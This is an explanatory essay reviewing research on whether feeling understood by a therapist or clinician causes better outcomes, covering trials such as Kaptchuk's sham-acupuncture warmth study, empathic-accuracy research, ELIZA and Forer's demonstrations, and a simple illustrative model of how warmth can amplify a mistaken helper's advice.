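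Researchers can't randomly assign people to have a good alliance with their therapist. Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, looked for a substitute in a trial of 308 people in a first or second episode of psychosis. The trial had randomly assigned them to routine care alone or to routine care plus either cognitive behavioural therapy or supportive counselling. For most people, routine care meant a hospital stay and antipsychotic medication. After 18 months, psychiatrists who didn't know which treatment people had received rated their symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, where a higher score is worse. People who had received either therapy scored about 6 points lower than those who had routine care alone, and the two therapies did equally well.

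Goldsmith and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of attending more sessions from the effect of attending them with a better alliance. Random assignment alone can't separate two effects, so they combined it with facts recorded at the start: years of education, how long the psychosis had gone untreated, how severe the symptoms were, and the treatment centre.

Suppose therapy beats routine care by 10 points among people with more education and by 4 points among people with less. The first group rates the alliance at 6 on average, and the second rates it at 4. If both groups attend equally often, the method attributes the 6-point difference in benefit to the 2-point difference in alliance.

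On a scale of 0 to 7, the estimated effect depended heavily on the alliance:

- At the best possible alliance, each extra session *lowered* the symptom score by 2.91 points (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 4.91).
- At the worst possible alliance, each extra session *raised* it by 7.74 points (1.03 to 14.45).

Goldsmith and colleagues called this the first demonstration that the alliance has a causal effect on symptoms and recommended against continuing therapy when the alliance is poor.

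The estimate of harm should be treated with caution because the model assumes a straight line between the two extremes. The two figures imply that the effect of a session is 7.74 − 1.52 × the alliance score, where a positive result means the patient got worse. The effect reaches zero at an alliance of about 5.1, so a patient who gave the therapist 5 out of 7 would have gained nothing. At the bottom of the scale, six weekly sessions and two boosters would make a person 62 points worse, which is ten times the average benefit of therapy in the trial. Probably very few people had an alliance near zero, so this figure extends the line far beyond most of the evidence. The case that therapy did serious damage is therefore weaker than the case that it did less good when the alliance was worse.

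Another trial of therapy for psychosis provides some support for harm. Goldsmith and colleagues describe an analysis by Dunn and others in which trying to deliver the full treatment to poorly engaged patients appeared to worsen their symptoms. However, that analysis concerned engagement with therapy and did not measure whether the patients felt understood.

The bigger problem is the assumption that instruments such as education change how much therapy helps *only* by changing attendance and the alliance. Education might also make it easier to follow an explanation of psychosis or complete written homework. The treatment centres may have differed in how skilled their therapists were, as well as how well liked. People whose psychosis had gone untreated for a long time might respond less to therapy however good the relationship was. In each case, the effect of something else would be mistaken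 for an effect of the alliance, and no statistical test can fully rule this out.

The study was also missing 45% of the alliance scores in the treated groups, which patients were supposed to give at the fourth session. The researchers used a method that fills such gaps on the assumption that the recorded data account for which scores are missing. People who disliked their therapist may have been the least likely to complete the form, which would break that assumption. The results were similar when the researchers included only people with complete data, but that analysis would have the same problem.

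The study is therefore better evidence of causation than a plain correlation, but much weaker evidence than a trial that randomly assigns people to a good or bad relationship. It also can't separate the therapist's contribution from the patient's, because therapists weren't assigned at random.

### Warmth by random assignment

Ted Kaptchuk, a placebo researcher at Harvard Medical School, led a trial that did assign people to a warm or a cool practitioner, though for a bowel disorder rather than in psychotherapy. In *Components of placebo effect*, Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome (recurrent abdominal pain with diarrhoea, constipation or both) to one of three groups for three weeks.

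One group stayed on a waiting list. The other two received sham acupuncture twice a week, with needles that retract into the handle instead of piercing the skin. In the "limited" group, the practitioner spent under five minutes on an introduction, said the study's instructions didn't allow conversation, placed the needles and left the room for 20 minutes.

In the "augmented" group, the first visit began with a 45-minute conversation in which the practitioner asked about the patient's symptoms, relationships and way of life, and about what the patient thought had caused the illness and what it meant to them. The practitioners followed a script that required a friendly manner, active listening, 20 seconds of thoughtful silence, an expression of confidence in acupuncture, and empathic remarks such as "I can understand how difficult IBS must be for you." The same four acupuncturists treated both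 groups.

| After three weeks | Waiting list | Limited contact | Warm contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall change (4 = none, 7 = substantially improved) | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Patients reporting adequate relief | 28% | 44% | 62% |
| Patients reporting moderate or substantial improvement | 3% | 20% | 37% |
| Fall in symptom severity (scale of 0 to 500) | 30 | 42 | 82 |
| Gain in quality of life (scale of 0 to 100) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 9.3 |

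The relevant comparison is between the last two columns, since both groups had the same sham treatment. Warm contact gave adequate relief to 18 more patients in every hundred. The groups differed by roughly half a standard deviation on overall change, symptom severity and quality of life, close to the gap between clients of high- and low-empathy therapists. Because the researchers assigned patients at random, neither early improvement nor an easy-going personality can explain the difference. The results were similar after six weeks among patients who continued with the sham treatment.

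The practitioners knew that the needles were fake, and much of their warmth was scripted. In Rogers's terms, they were not fully congruent, at least when they expressed confidence in the treatment. So showing empathy seems to help even when it is partly a performance. But the trial doesn't show that it helps without understanding, because the warm practitioners also spent 45 minutes learning about the patient and asking for clarification.

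Kaptchuk and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't separate warmth from empathy, time and positive expectations. *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"* points out that the warm practitioners also came across as competent. Expectation probably played a part. After six weeks, 84% of patients in the warm group believed they had received genuine acupuncture, compared with 56% in the limited group. At three weeks, when the researchers took their main measurements, the difference was smaller (84% versus 76%) and not statistically significant.

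Published responses to *Components of placebo effect* (2008) raised further problems. Simon Heyland and Jim Moorey, who worked in a psychotherapy service, thought the long conversation closely resembled a form of psychotherapy that had already helped people with this illness in two trials. Pearce pointed out that a practitioner who refuses to talk might make patients feel worse, which would exaggerate the benefit of warmth. Kaptchuk agreed that the limited condition was "unreal" and may have had this effect. The half a standard deviation is therefore the difference between a very attentive practitioner and an almost silent one. An ordinarily polite practitioner might fall anywhere in between.

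Patients reported all the outcomes themselves. This was partly unavoidable because irritable bowel syndrome had no objective measure of severity, but patients may have wanted to please a practitioner who had been kind to them. The nurses who carried out the assessments didn't know which group a patient was in, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The researchers also couldn't tell whether patients' bowels had changed or patients were paying less attention to their symptoms.

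### Have later trials found the same thing?

Later results are mixed. The published plan for a Korean trial, *Influence of the patient-practitioner interaction context on acupuncture outcomes in functional dyspepsia*, mentions an earlier study in which acid reflux patients improved more if they had a longer visit with the practitioner. The Korean trial had the opposite result. In *Influence of patient-clinician relationship style on acupuncture outcomes in functional dyspepsia*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2024), including Kaptchuk, gave real acupuncture to 73 people with persistent indigestion. The practitioners were either warm and patient-centred or more neutral and focused on the disease.

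Patients of the warm practitioners rated them as more empathic, but improved significantly less on the main symptom questionnaire than patients of the neutral practitioners. The researchers suggest that Korean patients may respond best to a different style. This is possible, but the trial had no patients from another country to compare them with. It was also small, and the groups did not differ on the other secondary outcomes, so it would be rash to conclude that warmth is harmful in Korea. The trial does show that raising perceived empathy doesn't guarantee a better outcome.

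A much larger British trial tested whether training practitioners helps patients. Bishop, Becque and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners*, randomly assigned 53 general practices to continue as usual or to offer staff a short online course in expressing empathy and realistic optimism. The trial included 233 practitioners and 1,682 patients, 806 of whom had muscle or joint pain. Practitioners with access to the course were more confident about communicating empathy, and still were after 34 weeks. But their patients felt no better able to cope with their illness, and average pain over six months differed between the groups by only 0.06 points on a scale of 0 to 10 (confidence interval −0.19 to 0.31).

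With so many patients, the trial had a good chance of detecting a worthwhile benefit. But staff could finish the online modules in under an hour, which may not be enough to change how they behave with patients. The difference between doctors with and without the training is also far smaller than the difference Kaptchuk tested, between 45 minutes of attention and near silence. The result counts against the idea that a little extra empathy training reliably relieves pain, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if patients received much more empathy.

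Observational research on acupuncture has also been inconsistent. According to *Expectancy after the first treatment and response to acupuncture*, early studies found that an empathic consultation predicted better results, but more recent ones did not.

### What is established about cause

The clearest causal evidence is that a combination of warmth, time, attention and confidence made people with irritable bowel syndrome feel considerably better than near silence did. In psychotherapy, a good relationship probably contributes something to improvement. Slightly fewer symptoms tend to follow a better session, and the psychosis trial also supports a causal effect, though under stronger assumptions. But some of the .28 correlation almost certainly comes from early improvement and from what clients bring with them, and nobody knows how much. There is even less evidence that feeling understood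 has an effect separate from the rest of the relationship.

Cuijpers and colleagues describe an experiment that would help test whether the alliance causes improvement. One group of therapists would keep the alliance steady, and the other would try to strengthen it during treatment. They consider this ethically difficult but not impossible. Therapists in the first group would need to be ordinarily friendly, since cold ones would repeat the problem with Kaptchuk's silent practitioners. Even then, therapists who worked harder on the relationship would probably learn more about their clients, so the experiment would also have to measure how well the therapists understood their clients.

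## Does it matter whether the helper really understands?

Clients who feel understood tend to do better in therapy, but therapists who can correctly predict how their clients would describe themselves seem to get hardly better results than therapists who can't. Elliott and colleagues found this contrast in their 2011 review when they separated the studies by how they had measured empathy:

| Measure of empathy | Samples | Correlation with outcome |
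|---|---|---|
| Clients' ratings | 38 | .32 |
| Observers' ratings | 27 | .25 |
| Therapists' ratings of themselves | 11 | .20 |
| Empathic accuracy | 5 | .08 |

Clients' ratings of how well they were understood had a correlation of .32 with outcome, which means that about 60% of clients in the top half for feeling understood also end up in the top half for outcome. The correlation for helpers' accuracy was .08, which makes the figure 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The accuracy correlation was not significantly different from zero and was significantly lower than the one for clients' ratings.

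Elliott and colleagues updated the review in 2018 and again found that clients', observers' and therapists' ratings all predicted outcome better than empathic accuracy did. They advised therapists, as quoted on the website Mad in America, not to "assume that they are mind readers" but to offer empathy that is "held lightly, ready to be corrected". This suggests that understanding still matters, but that a helper's first guess matters less than what the helper does when it is wrong.

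### Why does accuracy predict so little?

Five samples are too few to show that accuracy is useless. If they had about 61 clients each, the average in the 2011 review, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of .08 would run from slightly below zero to about .19. Accuracy could then be unrelated to outcome, or it could predict outcome nearly as well as therapists' ratings of themselves do.

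The measures were also crude, since therapists typically had to guess a client's answers to a whole questionnaire. If it lists ten symptoms and most anxious clients tick the same seven, a therapist who ticks those seven for everybody will match most clients well without listening to any of them. The scores will then depend mostly on how typical each client is. Ickes's moment-by-moment method is less prone to this problem, but as of 2011 nobody had used it to predict therapy outcomes.

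A therapist can also be right about a client's feelings and miss what the client is trying to say. Elliott and colleagues describe Mark, a waiter and would-be actor who came to therapy in a panic. The therapist said it was as if he didn't even know himself any more, and Mark answered, "Yes! That's it." He calmed down and began to talk about whether to give up acting for a steady job. But he had also said repeatedly that his anxiety might be related to his early relationship with his parents, and the therapist, who didn't usually focus on clients' pasts, didn't take this up. When she eventually did, Mark realised how neglected he had felt as a child, and over the following sessions he became less anxious. A checklist of Mark's symptoms would probably not have revealed her mistake. The reviewers picked this one case to illustrate the value of empathy, and Mark might have improved anyway.

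Clients' ratings of empathy have an advantage in these comparisons because clients often rate the outcome as well. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* reports a correlation of only .12 between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the clinician's empathy. Patients who rated their clinician as more empathic were less anxious after the consultation, more satisfied and emotionally better off, while clinicians' own ratings had no significant relation to any of these outcomes. Patients supplied both the empathy ratings and the outcomes, so a hopeful mood could have raised both. Clinicians' ratings don't measure accuracy either, but any measure that doesn't come from the patient has the same disadvantage.

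The usual outcome measures may also miss some kinds of understanding. If the sleepless man starts sleeping again, a symptom questionnaire will record a success whether or not his counsellor hears about the safety inspections.

### Can people feel understood when nobody understands them?

Three well-known demonstrations from the middle of the twentieth century suggest that they can, and rather easily.

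In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel described an experiment in which ten undergraduates believed they were helping to test a new way of giving advice on personal problems. Each explained a problem to a supposed counsellor in the next room and then asked at least ten questions over an intercom. The counsellor could answer only yes or no, and Garfinkel had fixed the sequence of answers in advance using a table of random numbers. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom and recorded their thoughts about it.

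The students heard the answers as advice. A Jewish student whose father was uneasy about his non-Jewish girlfriend asked whether he should keep dating her. When the counsellor said no, the student reflected that an outsider might see things he could not. When an answer contradicted an earlier one, students supposed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had changed his mind. The students themselves made the replies fit their problems, but they gave the counsellor credit for it.

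Bertram Forer, an American psychologist, reported a simpler test in 1949. He gave 39 students a personality questionnaire and, a week later, handed each a personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, taken mostly from an astrology book. One was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." On average, the students rated the sketch at about 4.3 out of 5 for how well it described them.

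The students were partly right, since most people do want others to like them, but they were wrong to think the sketch distinguished them from other people. Forer concluded that a person's agreement with a description is poor evidence that the test behind it works. Agreement with an empathic reflection is likewise poor evidence that the helper understands, since "You're afraid of letting everyone down" would fit many people who have just been promoted.

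The third demonstration was a computer program. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, and it worked roughly as follows:

1. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords and chose the one with the highest priority.
2. It split the sentence according to a pattern attached to that keyword, such as "I am" followed by anything.
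3. It swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the remaining fragment into a ready-made reply. "I am afraid of Sundays" might become "How long have you been afraid of Sundays?"
4. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

The program had no information about fear or Sundays. Weizenbaum explained that he had made it play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him develop the program for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room.

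This evidence has clear limits. Garfinkel had ten students and no comparison group, the secretary's story is an anecdote, and Forer's students were judging a test rather than a conversation. No one checked afterward whether the people involved were better off. The exchanges were also short, which gave people little time to notice that the replies didn't depend on what they meant. But the demonstrations do show that a person's feeling of being understood doesn't by itself prove that anyone has understood them.

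Garfinkel's experiment also shows how a conversation might help even if the helper understands nothing. His students had to state their problem, turn it into questions, and think aloud about each answer. Doing this may have made some of them clearer about what they wanted. Even a random "no" can be useful to someone who notices their disappointment at hearing it.

### Counting empathic reflections

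If the empathic signal were enough to help people, therapists who used more empathic reflections should get better results. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* tested this by pooling 43 samples with 2,710 clients. The meta-analysis counted any reply that was mainly meant to convey understanding, however well or badly the therapist did it. The average correlation with effectiveness was about .02, and it stayed near zero at each stage:

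| When researchers measured the effect | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Within the session, for instance in what the client said next | .02 |
| Straight after the session | .01 |
| At the end of therapy | .03 |

Reflections that add a guess about something the client has only implied did no better than simple ones. Elliott and his co-authors suggest that these guesses may be more likely to be wrong. Summaries that drew together several things the client had said (.15) and reflections of a client's wish to change (.12) did slightly better, but neither result was statistically significant. In an earlier count of 14 studies, eight had found no association between reflections and outcome, five a negative one, and only one a positive one.

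The average may be near zero because good reflections help and bad ones hinder, so they cancel out when researchers count them together. It may also be near zero because therapists adjust to their clients. Suppose a therapist offers 10 reflections to a client who explains himself easily and 30 to one who is confused and stuck. Even if every reflection helped, the confused client may still finish therapy in a worse state than the other. Counting reflections would then make them look useless or harmful.

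The reviewers also pulled the average towards zero by entering a correlation of 0 whenever a study reported a result only as not significant. Much of the research came from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out clients' own reasons for change. The clients were usually people who misused drugs or alcohol, so the result may not apply equally to someone who is grieving or depressed.

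Empathic replies may have small immediate effects that the pooled studies were too rough to detect. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) used a language model to rate what therapists and clients said in 1,573 sessions. After more empathic replies, clients tended to disclose more and to express more sadness and anxiety and less enjoyment. The associations were small, at most .12 on a scale similar to a correlation. Clients who express more sadness are also not necessarily getting better, although what they say may give the therapist something to work with.

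Understanding may not explain the whole gap between .02 for reflections and .28 for therapist empathy, because measures of therapist empathy also pick up warmth, tone and clients' goodwill. The reviewers also found no quantitative research on whether skilful reflections work better than clumsy ones, so the comparison shows only that using reflections more often doesn't reliably help.

### What happened when Paula's therapist guessed

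The same paper examines two moments in the therapy of a client referred to as Paula. She was in emotion-focused therapy, which helps people notice and work through their feelings, and finished with a good outcome. The paper uses conversation analysis, in which researchers transcribe every pause, sigh and nod to see how people respond to each other.

Near the end of therapy, Paula says she has begun to stand up for herself instead of withdrawing. She describes herself as a little on the aggressive side and worries about whether she can take control without going too far. Then she says, hesitantly, that it is coming along all right, and nods slowly. The therapist nods along with her and sums up by saying that Paula is finding a healthy balance, standing up for herself without being too aggressive. As the therapist adds that this need not put off everyone she meets, Paula talks over her in emphatic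 agreement.

The therapist's summary stays close to what Paula has said, covers both her pride and her worry, and gives her a chance to correct it. Her strong agreement is some evidence that the summary is right, and better evidence than a polite nod would be.

Earlier in the therapy, the therapist guesses at the self-criticism behind Paula's feelings of failure. Paula takes a deep breath, gives a long sigh, and stays silent for almost nine seconds before saying "no". She then begins to explain the feeling in her own way. The researchers describe the episode as a small break in the relationship, made worse because the therapist missed the signs that Paula was about to disagree.

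An attempt to understand has at least three steps. The client describes a difficulty and how they feel about it, the therapist says what they have understood, and the client confirms or rejects it. A wrong guess can be useful if the client objects and the therapist listens, because the therapist can then try again with better information. Elliott and his co-authors advise therapists to be more tentative the further they go beyond what the client has said, and to treat hesitation or lukewarm agreement as a sign that they have missed something.

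The sleepless man gave his counsellor a sign of this kind. When he replied that it had been a lot, he confirmed the counsellor's remark about an enormous weight but not the one about letting everyone down. A counsellor who noticed this could have asked, "But it isn't really about letting people down?" and might have heard about the inspections.

Two exchanges can show how correction works, but not how often it happens or how much it helps. Conversation analysts also judge success partly by whether the client agrees. By that standard, a client who enthusiastically accepts a wrong explanation looks much like one who has been understood.

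In *Attunement as the Core of Therapist-Expressed Empathy*, Macaulay, Toukmanian and Gordon studied what makes a therapist's reply seem empathic to observers. In therapy with 20 clients who had mild to moderate depression, observers rated therapists as more empathic when clients were exploring their experience in depth than when they weren't. Of three qualities of the therapists' replies (attunement, tentativeness and exploring meaning), only attunement predicted the empathy ratings by itself. This fits the idea that a reply has to suit the particular client, although observers may find "attuned" and "empathic" hard to tell apart.

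### Accuracy from one session to the next

Newer studies compare therapists' and clients' accounts after every session, which is a better test than having therapists complete one personality scale. *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions* (Atzil-Slonim, Bar-Kalifa and colleagues, 2019) followed 93 clients and 62 therapists at a university clinic. Clients reported their symptoms before each session and rated their positive and negative emotions afterwards. Therapists rated their own emotions and guessed their clients'.

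The analysis separates two kinds of error. Suppose a client rates her positive emotion at 3, 5 and 4 in three sessions. A therapist who guesses 2, 4 and 3 follows every rise and fall but is always a point too low. A therapist who guesses 4 each time is right on average but misses the changes. *Love Lost in Translation*, which applies a similar model to couples, explains that the model also allows for people's habit of assuming that others feel as they do. A cheerful therapist with a cheerful client may guess correctly without paying attention to the client.

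The therapists followed their clients' emotions fairly well, especially the negative ones, but they tended to overestimate negative emotions and underestimate positive ones. They also relied partly on their own feelings as a guide, which worked to some extent because therapists' and clients' emotions were correlated.

When therapists misjudged clients' positive emotions, clients reported more symptoms before the next session. A therapist who sees only distress might overlook a client's pleasure in having phoned an old friend and miss a chance to build on it. *Empathic Accuracy in the Therapy Room* (2020), Bar-Ilan University's announcement of the findings, said that therapists who judged positive emotions more precisely helped their clients achieve better outcomes. The study can't establish that this accuracy improved outcomes, because a client who is getting worse may show pleasure less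 clearly or report it less consistently. The client's decline could then explain both the therapist's lower accuracy and the higher symptom score.

Stolowicz-Melman, Lazarus and Atzil-Slonim (2023), in *Is Empathic Accuracy Enough?*, studied 81 clients and 50 therapists in a similar way, but asked clients to rate the quality of each session. This time only accuracy about negative emotions, not positive ones, went with better ratings. The association depended on how often therapists used exploratory techniques, which help clients look into their feelings, but not on how often they used directive ones. The researchers concluded that accuracy may help most when the therapist uses it to explore what the client feels. A therapist who correctly senses that a client is ashamed but never raises it may do the client little good.

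The two studies give each other only limited support. One links symptoms to accuracy about positive emotions, and the other links satisfaction with the session to accuracy about negative ones. Clients can also rate a session highly without improving. Both effects may be real, since noticing pain could make a session feel worthwhile and noticing pleasure could help recovery, but each needs repeating with a new group of clients.

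In *How therapists' emotion recognition relates to therapy process and outcome*, Abargil and Tishby (2022) gave therapists a separate test of recognising emotions instead of relying on their guesses about their own clients. The therapists' scores were related to how clients' alliance, emotional regulation and main complaint changed during therapy. This is useful evidence because a client's fondness for the therapist can't affect the therapist's test score. However, the study had only 33 client–therapist pairs and found associations with eight measures, some of which overlap, so it is hard to say how many would appear again in a larger sample.

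All of these studies concern emotions. Nobody in this research tested whether therapists knew what their clients were unhappy *about*.

### Repairing a breakdown in the relationship

When a misunderstanding becomes apparent, it can cause what psychotherapists call an alliance rupture. This is a breakdown in the client and therapist's agreement on goals or tasks, or a strain in their bond. Some clients confront the therapist, while others withdraw, perhaps by giving short answers or changing the subject.

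Ruptures tend to go with worse outcomes. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, found an average correlation of −.21, but they could use only four of 232 publications, with 301 clients in total. In one study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable moods and relationships, more ruptures in session 15 went with less improvement in symptoms of the disorder (−.43) but more improvement in problems with other people (.30). That might be chance in such a small group, or some clients may have been learning to disagree with someone.

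Repairing ruptures seems to help. An early meta-analysis by Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*, found a correlation of .24 between rupture-repair episodes and outcome, and Babl and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis that found .29. A 2019 book chapter, also titled *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*, describes a comparison of patients whose ruptures were repaired with patients whose ruptures were not, across 11 studies and 1,314 patients. According to *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018), a commentary on this research by Drug and Alcohol Findings, clients whose ruptures were resolved may do better than clients who had none.

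*Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* lists the main methods of repair. Therapists invite clients to talk about what went wrong, explore and validate their experience of it, and accept at least part of the responsibility. Therapists can learn from doing this. If Paula's therapist had asked about the sigh, she might have found out sooner that her guess was wrong.

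But the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of learning what was wrong. An apology could repair the bond even if the therapist misunderstood the problem. Clients who are already improving may also find it easier to forgive a mistake, which would produce the same correlation. Training therapists in repair would be a better test. So far it has had no significant effect on clients' outcomes, though there have been few trials. Drug and Alcohol Findings still advises therapists to assume that repair helps and to watch for subtle withdrawal. This is sensible, since asking a client whether something is wrong takes little effort.

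Repair also depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong, so it can't help a client who feels heard despite being misread.

### What the signal can do alone, and what needs understanding

Signs of empathy can keep a person talking and make them feel less alone with a problem, and may help them work something out for themselves. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) reports that insight is the outcome clients describe most often. Clients can reach some insights with little more from the helper than attention and time. If someone mainly needs to put a bad week into words, a helper who misses some of the details may do well enough.

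Understanding becomes necessary when the helper has to choose between responses. Suppose the sleepless man had been one of Garfinkel's students and had asked, "Should I report the inspections?" The counsellor would have answered yes or no from a table of random numbers, and the man would probably have found a reason why the answer was wise. He might have felt equally understood either way. But the right answer depends on how dangerous the missed inspections are, who else knows about them, and what would happen to him if he spoke up, and the counsellor could not have taken any of this into account.

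The same applies to less dramatic choices. A therapist who suggests exercises to build confidence needs to know whether lack of confidence is the problem, and one who encourages a client to leave a job needs to know why the client is unhappy there. The direct evidence that understanding improves outcomes is still weak, consisting of a few small studies of accuracy about emotions and some correlations with repair. The case for understanding in these situations rests more on the task itself, because a helper can't reliably choose the right advice for a problem they have misidentified.

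## When does felt empathy make a mistaken helper more harmful?

Feeling understood comforts people and makes them more likely to do what the helper suggests. If the helper has misread the problem, following the suggestion can harm them more than the comfort helped.

Suppose the sleepless man mentions that he spends his evenings reading his predecessor's files. The counsellor tells him to leave them alone for six months, saying they feed his self-doubt. This might be good advice for someone who lacks confidence, but here it keeps the missing safety inspections hidden for another six months. The man might have ignored a counsellor who seemed bored, but he listens to this one because she seems to know how he feels.

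Trust is probably much of the reason felt empathy can make a mistaken helper more harmful. *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"* argues that patients are more receptive to a warm doctor, and that a doctor who seems to understand them gives them more confidence that the treatment will suit them. That confidence is reasonable if the doctor does understand, but patients can also feel it when the doctor only appears to. *What Do Placebo and Nocebo Effects Have to Do With Health Equity?* describes good communication as crucial to whether patients follow medical advice.

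### A simple model

The following formula is an illustration, with made-up numbers, of how comfort and guidance combine:

net benefit = *c* + *f* [*ug* − (1 − *u*)*h*]

- *c* is the comfort of feeling understood.
- *f* is the chance that the person follows the helper's guidance.
- *u* is the chance that the helper has understood the problem.
- *g* is the gain from following guidance that fits the problem.
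- *h* is the loss from following guidance that doesn't fit.

The expression in square brackets is the average value of the guidance to someone who follows it. If the helper becomes warmer but comfort stays the same, only *f* rises. The extra warmth then benefits the person only if the bracketed value is above zero, which requires *u* to be greater than *h*/(*g* + *h*).

Suppose that comfort is worth 0.5, fitting guidance gains 2 and misfitting guidance loses 6. A loss three times the size of the gain might be realistic for a decision that is hard to undo, such as resigning or reporting an employer. The threshold is then 6/8, or 0.75. The table shows what happens if warmth raises the chance that people follow the guidance from 0.3 to 0.7:

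| Chance that the helper has understood | Net benefit, cooler helper (*f* = 0.3) | Net benefit, warmer helper (*f* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 1.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | −0.34 |

If the helper has a 90% chance of understanding, following the guidance is worth 1.2 on average (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6), so warmth helps. If the chance is 60%, following it is worth −1.2 (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6), and warmth turns a small benefit into a loss, even though the helper is right more often than not. In the 60% case, the expected harm from the guidance outweighs the comfort once people follow it more than about 42% of the time.

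The threshold is much lower when mistakes do little harm. If a counsellor suggests a daily walk, someone it doesn't help loses half an hour a day. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 0.5, the threshold is 0.2, so a warm helper who is usually wrong could still do some good.

The model leaves out several possible effects of warmth, such as increasing comfort as well as obedience. *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"* describes a trial by Fuentes and others in which 117 people with chronic back pain had either a real or a sham electrical treatment. Friendlier sessions improved the results of both, which suggests that warmth helps whether or not the treatment works, although those sessions also lasted about 30 minutes instead of five. In the example with a 60% chance of understanding, comfort would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.98 to offset the extra harm.

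Warmth may also improve a helper's understanding by encouraging people to say more. If it raised the chance of understanding from 0.6 to 0.69, the warmer helper would do no worse than the cooler one, and with any larger rise would do better. The sleepless man might well have told a counsellor he trusted about the inspections. But that information helps only if the counsellor is still willing to change their mind. A counsellor who has already decided that the problem is self-doubt could take another month of sleepless nights as more evidence for it.

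In the model, people also either follow guidance once or not at all. In practice, they may try it for two weeks, find that it doesn't work, and tell the helper, which limits the loss. Trust could make telling the helper easier, or it could lead them to blame themselves and keep following the guidance.

Coldness is not a safe alternative either, since the psychosis trial suggested that therapy with a poor alliance might itself do harm.

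### Do people believe a warm doctor more?

*Harnessing the placebo effect* (Howe, Goyer and Crum, 2017) tested whether a doctor's manner changes how much the doctor's words affect people. According to the British Psychological Society, the 164 healthy volunteers thought they were taking part in research on food preferences and needed an allergy test first. A woman acting as the doctor pricked their skin with histamine, which produces a small itchy bump called a wheal. She then applied a cream with no active ingredient. She told some volunteers it would stop the reaction and others it would make the reaction worse.

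She also varied her manner. To seem warm, she introduced herself, used the volunteer's name, made eye contact and sat close by, in a room with posters. To seem cold, she stared at her computer. To seem competent, she spoke fluently, wore a long white coat and kept the room tidy. To seem incompetent, she hesitated, wore a badge that called her a student doctor, and put the blood pressure cuff on upside down. Every visit was the same length, so extra attention can't explain the results, though it might explain those of Kaptchuk's acupuncture trial.

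When the doctor was both warm and competent, volunteers' wheals shrank more if she had said the cream would help than if she had said it would make things worse. When she was neither, what she said made no difference. When she was only one, the effect was in between, and it didn't seem to matter which.

This is good evidence that people respond more to what a warm, competent doctor tells them. It is weaker evidence that warmth strengthens both good and bad expectations, because a wider gap between the two groups could come entirely from the hopeful message working better. *Placebo and the law of identification* reports that volunteers who heard the discouraging message had larger reactions than people who received no cream, so that message did have an effect. But if warmth had made it more powerful, the largest wheals should have appeared with the warm, competent doctor. According to the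 American Medical Association's *Placebo effect may be harnessed to produce better care outcomes*, they appeared with the competent but cold one. In a passage that Mad in America's *The Power of Placebo is Strengthened* quotes, the researchers claim only that warmth and competence may strengthen positive expectations.

A kind doctor might also calm people, which might affect their skin. That could explain smaller wheals in general, but not why the doctor's message mattered more when she was warm and competent. Volunteers may also have paid less attention to a doctor who mumbled at a screen. The result would then reflect listening more than trust, although either would make people more likely to act on what a helper says.

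The volunteers also had no decisions to make. They sat still while their skin reacted, whereas the sleepless man has to resist opening the files every evening and has six months to change his mind. So the experiment supports the idea that people take a warm, competent doctor's word more seriously, but it doesn't show that they will act on bad advice.

### Comforting and reframing

The model separates comfort from guidance, and an experiment with friends and relatives suggests that the two have different effects. In *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, Nils and Rimé (2012) asked 89 psychology students to each bring someone close to them, usually a good friend. That person watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it with the student for five to ten minutes.

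The researchers secretly told some of the students to be empathic, by listening, showing sympathy and expressing understanding, and told the others to stay emotionally neutral. Half of each group also had to "reframe" the film by putting it in a more hopeful light. They told their friends, for instance, that footage like this had led Thailand to toughen its penalties for sex tourism, and that people also do wonderful things, such as developing vaccines. The other half gave no opinion. Two days later the friends returned and watched the film again.

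| Average rating by the person who saw the film | Empathy and reframing | Empathy only | Reframing only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset by the film, straight after the talk (1 to 10) | 6.50 | 7.55 | 5.82 | 6.65 |
| Upset by the film, on seeing it again two days later (1 to 10) | 6.09 | 7.15 | 5.30 | 7.02 |
| Closeness to the listener, straight after the talk (1 to 7) | 6.43 | 6.50 | 6.05 | 5.86 |
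| Benefit felt from the talk, two days later (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 4.47 | 4.23 | 3.70 |

Reframing made people less upset, both right after the conversation and two days later. The difference after two days was about 0.6 standard deviations, similar to the gap between clients of high- and low-empathy therapists.

Right after the conversation, people with empathic listeners were slightly more upset than those with neutral ones, perhaps because they had gone back over their feelings without changing their view of the film. They also felt closer to the listener and less lonely, but all of these effects had disappeared two days later.

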